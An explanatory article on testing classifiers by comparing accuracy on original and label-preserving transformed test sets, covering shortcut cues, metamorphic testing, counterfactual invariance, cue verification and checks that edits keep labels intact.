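# Testing classifiers on original and meaning-preserving transformed test sets

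## What a paired test compares

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect inputs with their correct labels, train a model on most of them and keep the rest as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of the test set it labels correctly.

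Accuracy measures how often a model is right, not which features of the input led to its answers. A cue is any feature that a model could use to predict the label, and some cues accompany the label in the data without making it correct. For instance, doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around a skin lesion that they judge to be cancerous. The ink doesn't make the lesion malignant, but when Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and colleagues tested a neural network on close-up skin images, ink markings raised its melanoma scores and, as a result, its rate of false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). Much of the literature calls misleading cues like this one spurious features or shortcuts.

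A paired test checks whether a model relies on such a cue. The tester starts with the test examples as first collected, called the original set, and alters the suspected cue in each one while trying to keep its correct label the same. An alteration that keeps the correct labels is a label-preserving transformation, and the examples it produces form the transformed set. The same model then labels both sets, and the tester compares its answers example by example. The gap is accuracy on the original set minus accuracy on the transformed set, in percentage points.

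### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Developers usually draw an ordinary test set at random from the same collection as the training data. A cue that accompanies the label in training therefore accompanies it in testing too, and a model that has learned the cue still scores well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which shortcut features give good results on the training data and on test data from the same source, but poor results on inputs from elsewhere.

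Models with nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test set can perform very differently on altered examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test examples. The researchers also tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that labels a pair "follows" whenever the two sentences share their words gets all of these wrong. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

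Choosing among the hundred copies by their ordinary scores would have been little better than choosing at random. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with another hundred models, using a larger BERT, and found ordinary accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4%. They also ranked the models by ordinary accuracy and by accuracy on the full collection of trick sentences that includes the subject-object swaps. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

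Both experiments used purpose-built sentences rather than altered copies of ordinary sentences. They showed that models with equal scores can have learned different rules. A better way to test whether a particular cue affects a particular model is to change only that cue.

### The exclamation-mark example

A test set might contain 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, with exclamation marks in 40 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones. One model has learned only to answer "positive" if a review contains an exclamation mark and "negative" otherwise. The tester deletes every exclamation mark and runs the model again.

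| Reviews | Number | Original set | Marks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with mark | 40 | right | wrong |
| Positive, without mark | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| Negative, with mark | 10 | wrong | right |
| Negative, without mark | 40 | right | right |
| Accuracy | 100 | 80% | 50% |

With no marks left, the model labels all 100 reviews negative and is right about the 50 that are, so its score falls 30 points, from 80% to 50%. A second model also scored 80% on the original set, but it uses the meaning of the words, and its 20 errors might have been on sarcastic reviews. Deleting the marks does not change its answers, so it scores 80% again.

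The gap of 30 is a net figure. The model's predictions went from right to wrong on 40 reviews and from wrong to right on 10. That makes 50 correctness flips, which are pairs where the model is right on one version and wrong on the other.

A paired test needs to use the same model on both test sets. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on data in which an irrelevant context accompanied the target class, then compared each classifier's results with that context present and absent. Because the classifier was the same in both conditions, the paper could attribute the difference to the context. It also found that planting a cue in the training data does not guarantee that a model will use it, since one pairing, Dog-Clock, showed no evidence of shortcut learning.

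### The origin in software testing

Software engineers made comparisons of this kind before anyone applied them to language models, but for a different reason. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that the route is the shortest, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester therefore runs the program in both directions. If the lengths differ, the program has an error, even though the true distance remains unknown. The tester can also split the route at a point along the way and check that the shortest distances of the two legs add up to the length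 of the whole.

Metamorphic testing is the name that Chen and colleagues gave to the method. In its usual modern form it rests on an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, R_in is a relation between the inputs ("the same journey, reversed"), and R_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs ("equal length"). In the film-review test, R_in is "the same review with its exclamation marks deleted" and R_out is "the same label".

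Later work most often cites CheckList, a testing method with accompanying software, for bringing metamorphic testing into language processing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) credit metamorphic testing as the inspiration for their invariance tests, which apply a label-preserving change to a text and expect the prediction to stay the same. In late 2019, they tested commercial sentiment services on unlabelled tweets to airlines. One test replaced a place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada" in "I want you guys to be the first to fly to Cuba", which should not change the sentiment. Google's service failed on 20.8% of these pairs, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%, where a failure meant that the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. These systems are now old, but the test design is still used.

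### What known labels add

Metamorphic testing is appealing largely because it doesn't need labels. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that hiring people to label millions of test inputs is often not feasible, whereas a tester can define a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs. However, agreement between two outputs doesn't show that either is correct. A model that labels every input "positive" passes every invariance test but scores 50% on the hundred film reviews.

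Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens in practice. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models (versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) with 36 relations, on data for which the correct answers to the original inputs were available. On average the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The labels allowed a finer division:

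- In about 53% of tests the relation held and the original answer was right.
- In about 27% the relation held although the original answer was wrong.
- In about 11% the relation failed although the original answer was right, so the fault probably lay in the answer to the altered input.
- In about 10% the relation failed and the original answer was wrong.

The 27% figure stands out. A classifier that mislabels the original input often gives the transformed input the same wrong label, and a tester who doesn't have the correct labels sees only that the two agree. When the two labels differ, the difference alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

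When the tester has labels and the transformation preserves them, each label applies to both versions, so the tester can grade both answers. In the film review example, the tester could see without labels that 50 answers changed, and conclude that the model responds to the marks. The tester needs labels to see that 40 of those answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, or that the model that relies on meaning made the same 20 mistakes on both versions.

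This comparison assumes that the edit preserved the correct label, which was often not the case in Cho and colleagues' experiments. They checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged only about 62% of them genuine. Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. For example, one automatic misspelling changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul".

### Counterfactual invariance

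Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement behind these tests a mathematical form. Let f be the model, X the input and Z something that should not influence the answer, such as whether a review contains an exclamation mark. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

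f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ that Z can take, with exceptions allowed only in cases that have probability zero.

This is stricter than requiring a small gap. It applies to each input separately, so flips in opposite directions cannot cancel out. It also covers changes that a given test may leave out. Deleting exclamation marks altered only the 50 reviews that had any, and the mark-counting model changed its answer on those. The model fails the definition on all 100 reviews, because adding a mark to any of the other 50 would also change its answer.

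The condition "all else fixed" in the definition is hard to meet. No dataset contains both the review someone wrote and the one the same person would have written without the exclamation mark, so a paired test uses an edited copy in place of the second. A calmer reviewer might also have chosen different adjectives, so deleting the exclamation mark tests the effect of the punctuation but not of the mood behind it.

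Could one skip the editing and use ordinary data? A tester might take all the positive reviews and compare the model's answers on those with marks and those without, then do the same for the negative ones. Veitch and colleagues show that, for data in which the label shapes the text, an invariant model must answer alike in the two groups. The converse does not hold. A model might move as many reviews towards "positive" as towards "negative" when the marks change, and the group averages would match while individual answers jumped about. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) goes further and concludes that statistical independence of this kind gives little assurance about how invariant a model is. That is a good argument for taking the trouble to build pairs. (What invariance implies for accuracy on other data is a further question, which comes up with retraining.)

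### Who decides that a cue is spurious

The formula does not determine what Z should be. Veitch and colleagues state that calling a dependency spurious is "a problem-specific judgement", which the analyst has to make with a particular use in mind. Two of their examples show why.

Whether an edit makes a fair paired test depends on the task. Suppose a shop's model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction. That looks like a defect, since a complaint can be as useful to a buyer as praise. The same edit is not a fair test of a model that predicts the star rating that goes with a film review, because it changes the correct answer. The rating model should respond to sentiment but not to something like genre, so its prediction should stay the same when the name of Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, is replaced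 with that of Hugh Grant, known for romances.

The examples also differ in the direction of causation. Readers vote after reading a review, so its text influences its helpfulness score. A film reviewer forms an opinion before writing, so the rating influences the text. Even within the helpfulness task, the judgement depends on why sentiment predicts the score. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Or book buyers may be both more cheerful and more willing to vote reviews helpful than buyers of other goods, in which case sentiment only indicates the type of product.

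Surgical ink is a similar case. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor's markings may reflect information the photograph doesn't otherwise contain, so the most accurate possible model for that collection of images would have to use them. Ink is misleading because the model is meant to be used during diagnosis, before anyone has drawn on the skin. It might be a sensible cue for a program that sorts photographs after the doctor has finished.

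Under one of the relations that Cho and colleagues catalogued, changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the predicted sentiment stronger. The labels in the film-review test stay correct when exclamation marks are deleted, because they are only positive and negative, and a positive review is still positive without its mark. If the labels were five grades of enthusiasm, deleting the marks might change some of them.

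### Three neighbouring tests

A search for worst-case inputs also alters examples and checks for errors, but it tries many alterations against a particular model and keeps whichever one causes an error. Success proves that a damaging input exists, which is what a security engineer needs to know, but the failure rate depends on how extensive the search was. A paired test, as defined here, fixes the change beforehand. When Ribeiro and colleagues added random web addresses and user names to tweets, without trying to pick harmful ones, up to 24.8% of a service's predictions changed. They list worst-case security problems among the things that CheckList does not cover.

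Another approach is to collect new data, for example by photographing the same kinds of object under a different protocol. This may come closer to the conditions of actual use. But a new photograph has no counterpart in the original set, and it can differ from the old ones in lighting, angle, background and difficulty at the same time. If accuracy falls, the tester still has to work out what in the new data caused the drop.

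A label-changing edit is a small change that makes a different label correct. For example, if "a great film" becomes "a dreadful film", the model's answer should change from positive to negative. Such edits catch a fault that invariance tests cannot. A model that answers "positive" to everything gives the same answer when exclamation marks are deleted, so it passes that invariance test, but it gets the edited review wrong.

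## Naming the suspected cue and choosing the transformation

The tester has to name a cue, the label it favours, and the answers that should change if the model uses it, because a worry such as "the model relies on superficial features" is too vague to test. In the film-review example, the suspicion is that an exclamation mark makes the model more likely to answer "positive". If so, deleting the marks should turn some "positive" answers into "negative" ones, and only among the 50 reviews that had marks. The other 50 are identical in both sets, so a changed answer there would point to a fault in the test.

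It helps to write the cue as a rule that a computer can apply, such as "the text contains an exclamation mark". The tester can then count how often the cue appears with each label and check that an edit removed it. Both are difficult with a vague cue such as "an excitable tone".

The worry also contains two claims. The first is that the cue accompanies the label in the training data, which a tester can establish by counting. The second is that the model has come to use the cue, which requires an experiment on the model to establish. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two for detectors of fake speech.

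### From candidate cues to verified ones

Testers often list suspected cues from experience. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step and tests it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules out the second, and "neutral" otherwise. The models tested were BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar in design to BERT but trained more extensively.

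GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first received small batches of training pairs without their labels. It proposed 625 candidate surface patterns that recurred in the pairs and wrote each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each line of code against the description of its pattern, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. Discarding broken rules and merging near-duplicates left 172 rules.

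The program then computed an odds ratio for each rule and label, which is the odds of the label among pairs with the cue divided by the odds among pairs without it. For example, one rule checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "didn't". About 53% of the pairs that fit this rule were contradictions, or odds of 1.13 to 1. Among the remaining pairs, the share works out at about 28%, or 0.4 to 1. The odds ratio is 2.86. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "never" alone, but it applies to the whole list of words. The program kept a rule if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 and statistically significant in one part of the data, and again in a part held back for checking. It then selected ten of the remaining rules, using a score that combined the strength of the association with how common and how reliable the cue was.

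The next step, the first to use the trained models, tested each cue on examples where it points to the wrong label, such as pairs with "not" in the second sentence that are not contradictions. A model that uses the cue should predict "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed this test for both models. But sentences with negation may also differ from other sentences in other ways, so passing does not prove that the negation itself causes the additional "contradiction" predictions.

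In the last step, GPT-4o rewrote examples to make the rule false while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and Qwen3-32B labelled each rewritten example without seeing the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava then compared the model's probability for the favoured label before and after the edit. They counted a cue as verified if the average drop was more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level.

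Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the verdicts were the same across three training runs of each model. The largest effects came from three rules about how many words the two sentences share. Editing out the overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, while editing out negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. These figures are upper limits on each cue's effect, because GPT-4o removed several cues together when they occurred in the same example.

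### Why a correlation in the data is not enough

The most useful result is a difference between the two models that statistics computed from the data alone could not have shown. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, so every cue had the same correlation with its label for both, and they were tested on the same edited sentences. One cue, with an odds ratio of 5.39 for contradiction, is a first sentence containing "there", "was", "is" or "are" paired with a second containing "no" or "none". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

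Ravuru and Srivastava also point to their strongest correlation, but this example is less convincing. Pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet the cue failed verification on both models. However, the test used only 27 edited pairs, against 421 for the negation words. The average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as the fall for negation. By the paper's own calculation, a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size, so it remains unclear whether the models use this cue.

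For sentiment, the procedure found lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb" in two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these lists, five from one collection and eight from the other, occurred often enough to test on BERT. None passed, and the average change in probability was below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the opinion that the label records. BERT may still use these words. The edit had to keep a negative review negative, so when it removed "terrible", other wording had to convey the criticism, and BERT may have responded to that wording instead.

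A person still has to judge whether a verified cue is misleading. When the same procedure was run on a collection of online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic", all ten cues passed verification for both models. Six were lists that included words for race, religion or sexual orientation, the sort of cue a developer would want to catch. But the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity classifier has good reason to respond to. A person also has to add any cues, such as tone or topic, that a short rule cannot express.

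### Removing, randomising or contradicting the cue

Once the cue has a name, the tester can remove it, randomise it so that it no longer goes with either label, or make it point to the wrong label. Adding it to every example works much like removal, since a cue that is always present carries no more information than one that is always absent. The model that answers "positive" whenever it finds an exclamation mark would give these results on the hundred film reviews:

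| Exclamation marks | Accuracy | Errors on 50 positive reviews | Errors on 50 negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted everywhere | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Added everywhere | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Assigned by coin toss | about 50% | about 25 | about 25 |
| On negative reviews only | 0% | 50 | 50 |

The model that uses the meaning of the words scores 80% in every row.

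Deleting the marks and adding them everywhere give the same accuracy and the same 30-point gap, but deletion causes errors on positive reviews and addition causes them on negative reviews. A tester who added marks and checked only the positive reviews would see accuracy rise from 80% to 100% and might conclude that the marks did no harm. The statement under test therefore has to include which answers should change.

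Removal measures how well the model does without the cue. Randomising leaves the cue in the inputs but breaks its link with the label, so the fall in accuracy shows how much of the original score depended on that link. Contradiction tests whether the cue can override the rest of the input. The 0% in the last row is not an estimate of the model's accuracy in use, because no website has exclamation marks in all of its complaints and none of its praise.

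Contradicting the cue is also a more sensitive test than deleting it when a model uses the cue only some of the time. Suppose a third model classifies 80 of the reviews correctly from their words and relies on the exclamation mark for the other 20, which are ambiguous and have marks in the same proportions as the whole set. It scores 96% on the original set, 90% with the marks deleted (a 6-point drop) and 80% with contradictory marks (a 16-point drop).

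In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) encountered this difference when testing CodeBERT, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT, three models that classify program code as vulnerable to attack or not. They renamed variables consistently, which leaves the correct label unchanged because a variable's name has no effect on what a program does. In one version of the test, the new names were random. In another, vulnerable code received common names that appeared only in the non-vulnerable training examples, and non-vulnerable code received common names that appeared only in the vulnerable ones.

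The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models on two datasets, Devign and Big-Vul. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of flagged pieces that are vulnerable with the proportion of vulnerable pieces that the model flags. The opposite-class names come from the five most common.

| Variable names | Devign | Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61–0.63 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Random | 0.61–0.63 | 0.32–0.36 |
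| Typical of the opposite class | 0.52–0.58 | 0.18–0.26 |

On Devign, random names made no difference to the scores, so a tester who tried nothing else would have concluded that none of the three models relied on names. Random names only remove whatever the original names contributed, while names from the opposite class can also push the model towards the wrong answer. CodeBERT gave one function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable. The probability fell to 23% after Rahman and colleagues replaced names such as "nbits" and "inverse" with "dst0" and "out0".

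They also suspected that the models relied on the names of API calls, the ready-made functions a program uses. Changing a call can change what the program does, so they instead inserted extra calls typical of the opposite class, behind a condition that is never true. UniXcoder's F1 score on Devign fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Inserting random code that never runs lowered it only to 0.62.

Other studies of code report similar results. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which misleading names did more damage than random strings. The paper itself studies a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also finds that language models' performance on code depends on informative names, even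 when renaming leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but it does not identify the mechanism inside the models.

A description of a test needs to state which examples are edited, because the same edit can have different effects depending on which examples receive it. In fake-speech detection, one suspected cue is the silence at the start of a recording. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence to recordings from ASVspoof 2021, a standard test collection. For one detector, adding silence only to the fake recordings raised the penalty score for its errors by 57%, while adding it to both genuine and fake recordings lowered the score by 20%. Their explanation is that the collection's makers had trimmed silence from the genuine recordings, so adding it everywhere partly restored the conditions of training.

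To make the cue contradict the correct label, the tester must know that label. The cue must also be able to take a value typical of another class, as in images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### Targeted and broad changes

Deleting exclamation marks alters one feature of a review. Paraphrasing it may alter its vocabulary, length, word order and punctuation all at once. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, compared 17 kinds of change to text, from misspellings to rewriting in Singaporean English. They tested each on about 100 examples per classification task, with eight models ranging from BERT to GPT-5. For most tasks their score is the percentage of correctness flips in either direction. For finding names, where an answer can be partly right, it is the average change in the score for each example. These are averages across the eight models:

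| Change | Sentiment | Finding names | Resolving pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive voice | 6.8% | 7.7% | 26.2% |
| Capitalisation | 2.5% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Punctuation | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% |

A change may be harmless in one task but cause serious problems in another. Capital letters help mark names, so it makes sense that altering them matters more for finding names than for judging sentiment.

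The 26.2% for pronouns shows that the models are unstable, but not why. In this task, the model chooses which of two people a pronoun refers to. Changing "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" alters the verb, adds words and puts Tommy first. A model that tends to choose whoever is named first might change its answer, and so might one that handles passive verbs badly. To separate the two explanations, a tester could try "It was Tommy that Billy beat", which puts Tommy first but keeps the verb active.

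In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) make the same complaint about image tests that alter lighting, texture and objects together. Their tool generates a picture and then adjusts one feature at a time. Changing a face's eyebrows or the sunlight lowered the confidence of a classifier that detects glasses, and some such changes caused an error. The features do not separate perfectly, so an edit to the glasses can slightly alter the shading around them.

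Research on code includes tests that change several features of a program at once and tests that change only one. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) cites a fall of up to 70% in language models' coding performance under changes that preserve a program's meaning. Renaming variables was only one of those changes, so the fall cannot be attributed to names alone. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a test that gave models for repairing vulnerable code ten cases they had already solved, with only the local variables renamed. The models failed on 40% to 70% of them. In one case, changing "plenbytes" to "nbytes" was enough to cause a failure. Ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the names were the only change.

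A broad change can also remove evidence the model should use. When Rubio and colleagues filtered out all sound below 2 kHz from genuine and fake recordings, the cost of errors more than doubled for every detector, including those whose training had made them largely insensitive to added silence. They attribute the increase to the loss of real traces of speech synthesis, so it is poor evidence that the detectors relied on a misleading cue.

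Targeted changes have the opposite weakness, since they can fail to detect a model's reliance on a cue. The 1.5% for punctuation in sentiment analysis does not rule out that those models rely on exclamation marks, because the test also included added commas and missing spaces. One of its examples turns "It's worth tracking down." into "It's worth tracking down!" If a model already labels that review positive, adding another positive cue won't change the label. Broad changes can also fail to detect a cue. If a paraphrase rewrites every word but keeps the exclamation marks, a model that uses only exclamation marks will score the same on both test sets.

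A tester can reasonably start with broad changes to find where a model is unstable, then use targeted ones to find the cause. If the model performs equally well on the original and transformed test sets, the tester should check that the edit changed the suspected cue in a direction that could have altered the model's answer.

### Fixing the list before seeing results

Rahman and colleagues designed their opposite-class names after random renaming had failed to lower the models' performance. This was sensible exploration, and they published the random result alongside the others. They also chose the names by their frequency in the training data, not by trying names on each model until one caused an error. But a tester who keeps redesigning the transformation until accuracy falls has turned a paired test into a worst-case search, and the more changes they try, the more likely it is that one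 will lower accuracy by chance. A developer who wants the model to pass is tempted instead to stop at the first change that produces no gap.

Writing the list down before testing guards against both. Ravuru and Srivastava took their ten cues from the data before testing BERT or RoBERTa, so they tested both models on the same list and counted the cues that failed verification as results too. For the film reviews, the tester would write down the cue, the label it favours, whether they will delete the marks or move them to the negative reviews, and which answers they expect to change. If the results suggest a better transformation, the tester can write a new plan and try it on reviews that weren't used in the first test.

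## Making the transformed set and checking that labels survive

After writing down the cue and the change, the tester produces the altered examples. The edits are meant to preserve the labels, but someone has to check that they do. If an edit changes the correct answer and the tester keeps the old label, a model that answers correctly counts as wrong, and its "error" looks just like reliance on a cue.

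Methods of producing a transformed set differ in how well they protect the label:

| Method | Why the label should survive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as deleting a character | The rule alters nothing that bears on the answer | The rule meets an unforeseen case, or never takes effect |
| Program refactoring tool | The new code behaves like the old on every input | The tool mishandles unusual code |
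| Template with slots to fill | The author set the label when writing the template | The label satisfies the template's rule but is wrong |
| Image editing | The edit leaves the object itself alone | The edit hides or alters part of the object |
| Rewriting by a language model | The model has instructions to keep the meaning | The rewrite drops, adds or shifts a detail |

### Rules, code tools, templates and images

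You can often tell from reading a fixed rule whether it could change an answer, but the rule may still cause problems in particular examples. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) inserted city names into multiple-choice items, and some became plausible answers to questions about places. A rule can also have no effect. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that stored a formatting change in a field that the code assembling the model's input never read. Such a test preserves every label and shows a gap of zero, which a careless tester could report as robustness. Comparing the original and transformed inputs after all processing would catch the fault.

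For program code, the guarantee that labels survive can be exact. In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024) call two pieces of code equivalent if, on every input, they make the same changes to values and have the same side effects. They wrote seven rules to satisfy this definition, such as reversing the condition of an if-else statement and swapping its branches. With these rules, they made 3.2 million new examples from the 188,636 in Big-Vul. They infer from the definition that the rules don't change whether code is vulnerable or safe.

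Such rules are difficult to apply to real code. For instance, converting a "for" loop into a "while" loop in C can change what the program does if the loop contains a "continue" statement. In the "for" loop, "continue" still advances the counter, but in a carelessly converted "while" loop it skips that step, and the loop may never end.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked published tools for faults of this kind. They took 39 transformations from four publications that described them as behaviour-preserving, applied them to C and C++ functions from Devign, and read up to 20 results from each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. One moved the definition of a loop counter inside the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. A renaming tool did not handle functions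 that contain assembly code. Hort and colleagues attributed such failures to differences between datasets, so a transformation that worked in one study needs checking again in the next.

Running a project's own tests is a check that takes less work. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, applied each of 14 transformations wherever it fitted in three Python projects and ran the projects' test suites, about 43,000 tests in all. Every test gave the same result as before. They note that this doesn't prove the code's behavior is unchanged, because the tests cover only some of what the code does. That limit matters most when the label is "vulnerable", since many vulnerabilities appear only on inputs that ordinary tests don't include.

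Labels assigned by a template's rule can be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) inspected suspicious items in published test sets and found responses marked as correct because they satisfied the rule, although the rejected response served the request better. Many came from a template for varying style in RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, which score chatbots' answers. The audit also found mistakes in older collections, such as the school maths problems of GSM8K, that later test sets had copied into many variants. If a label is wrong in both the original and transformed versions, it creates no false gap, because the same answer gets the same grade in each. In a two-class task, however, a real change from right to wrong is then counted as wrong to right, and vice versa, so the original labels need checking too.

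There is no definition of equivalence for edited images like the one for code. Painting out the surgical ink on a skin photograph may also smooth the edge of the lesion, which doctors use in diagnosis, so people have to check the results. *INFACT* (2026) had three people review 200 altered items for each type of edit to its questions about video clips. For every type except misleading captions, between 98.5% and 100% of the items could still be answered, and the original label held for at least 99.5% of those. With misleading captions, 94.0% could still be answered and 94.5% of those kept their label, so about 11% of the items were unusable.

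### An early audit of altered text

Wording is harder to change safely. Two early tools, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, replace words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might also judge the edited review negative.

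Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on how much a new word or sentence could differ from the original, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4. The share of texts on which the tool could make BERT fail fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets, and on one collection of film reviews it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Some of the earlier successes may have been valid, since stricter limits also exclude some good edits.

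These tools keep only the edits that change the classifier's answer. A good classifier changes its answer when the meaning changes, so the tools also tend to keep edits that alter the meaning. A tester who uses a fixed transformation but looks only at the changed answers has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 3% of edits reverse the label and a model wrongly changes its answer on another 3%. About half of the changed answers are then correct, because the edit reversed the label. This may partly explain the false alarms in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

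Morris and colleagues recommend asking reviewers directly whether the meaning survived, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. But a change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does so if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. A safer method is to have reviewers label the altered example themselves, without seeing the original label, and then compare the two labels.

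### A paraphrase pipeline, step by step

A language model can reword a text more naturally than a synonym tool, but it guarantees nothing about the label, so the tester has to rely on checks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from two factual collections, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. Their automatic pipeline had four steps:

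1. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote each question several times. Each request included a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual, and an instruction not to change the meaning.
2. A filter removed near copies. It divided the number of words that the two versions shared by the length of the shorter version, and rejected the rewrite if the result was 0.8 or more.
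3. GPT-4.1-mini then acted as judge, answering yes or no to whether the rewrite kept the same meaning without adding or removing constraints.
4. A smaller model trained on MNLI scored whether each version entailed the other. A rewrite had to reach 0.75 in both directions.

Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA.

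The overlap filter is strict with short questions. "Who wrote the novel Emma?" has five words, and "Who was the author of the novel Emma?" repeats four of them, so the overlap is exactly 0.8 and the filter rejects the rewrite. "Emma is a novel by which writer?" repeats only two and passes. The filter suits a general test of paraphrasing but not a targeted test. For example, deleting the exclamation marks from film reviews leaves every word in place, so the filter would reject the entire transformed set.

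The entailment check runs both ways because a single direction can miss added or lost details. "Anna bought six red apples" entails "Anna bought six apples", but the reverse doesn't hold. The checking model may also rely on word overlap, as BERT and RoBERTa did after training on MNLI. It may then accept a rewrite that keeps most of the words but changes who did what to whom.

### When one model writes and judges

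In this study, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases. It was also one of the 13 models under test and one of four models that graded the answers to factual questions. If it misreads a condition while rewriting a question, it may misread the same condition while judging and approve the faulty paraphrase.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that language models acting as judges tend to score their own answers higher than reference judgments do, although larger models did so less. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tried to remove this bias by having the judge paraphrase a competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style, but the bias increased. Both papers are about judging which of two answers is better, not whether two questions mean the same, so they make a shared blind spot plausible but don't measure it.

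*PTEB* (2025) used Gemma 3 27B both to paraphrase texts and to rate how similar each paraphrase was in meaning to the original, then repeated the ratings with models from other developers, which also gave high scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to reword a set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the syntax, and three people to judge whether each pair of versions set the same task.

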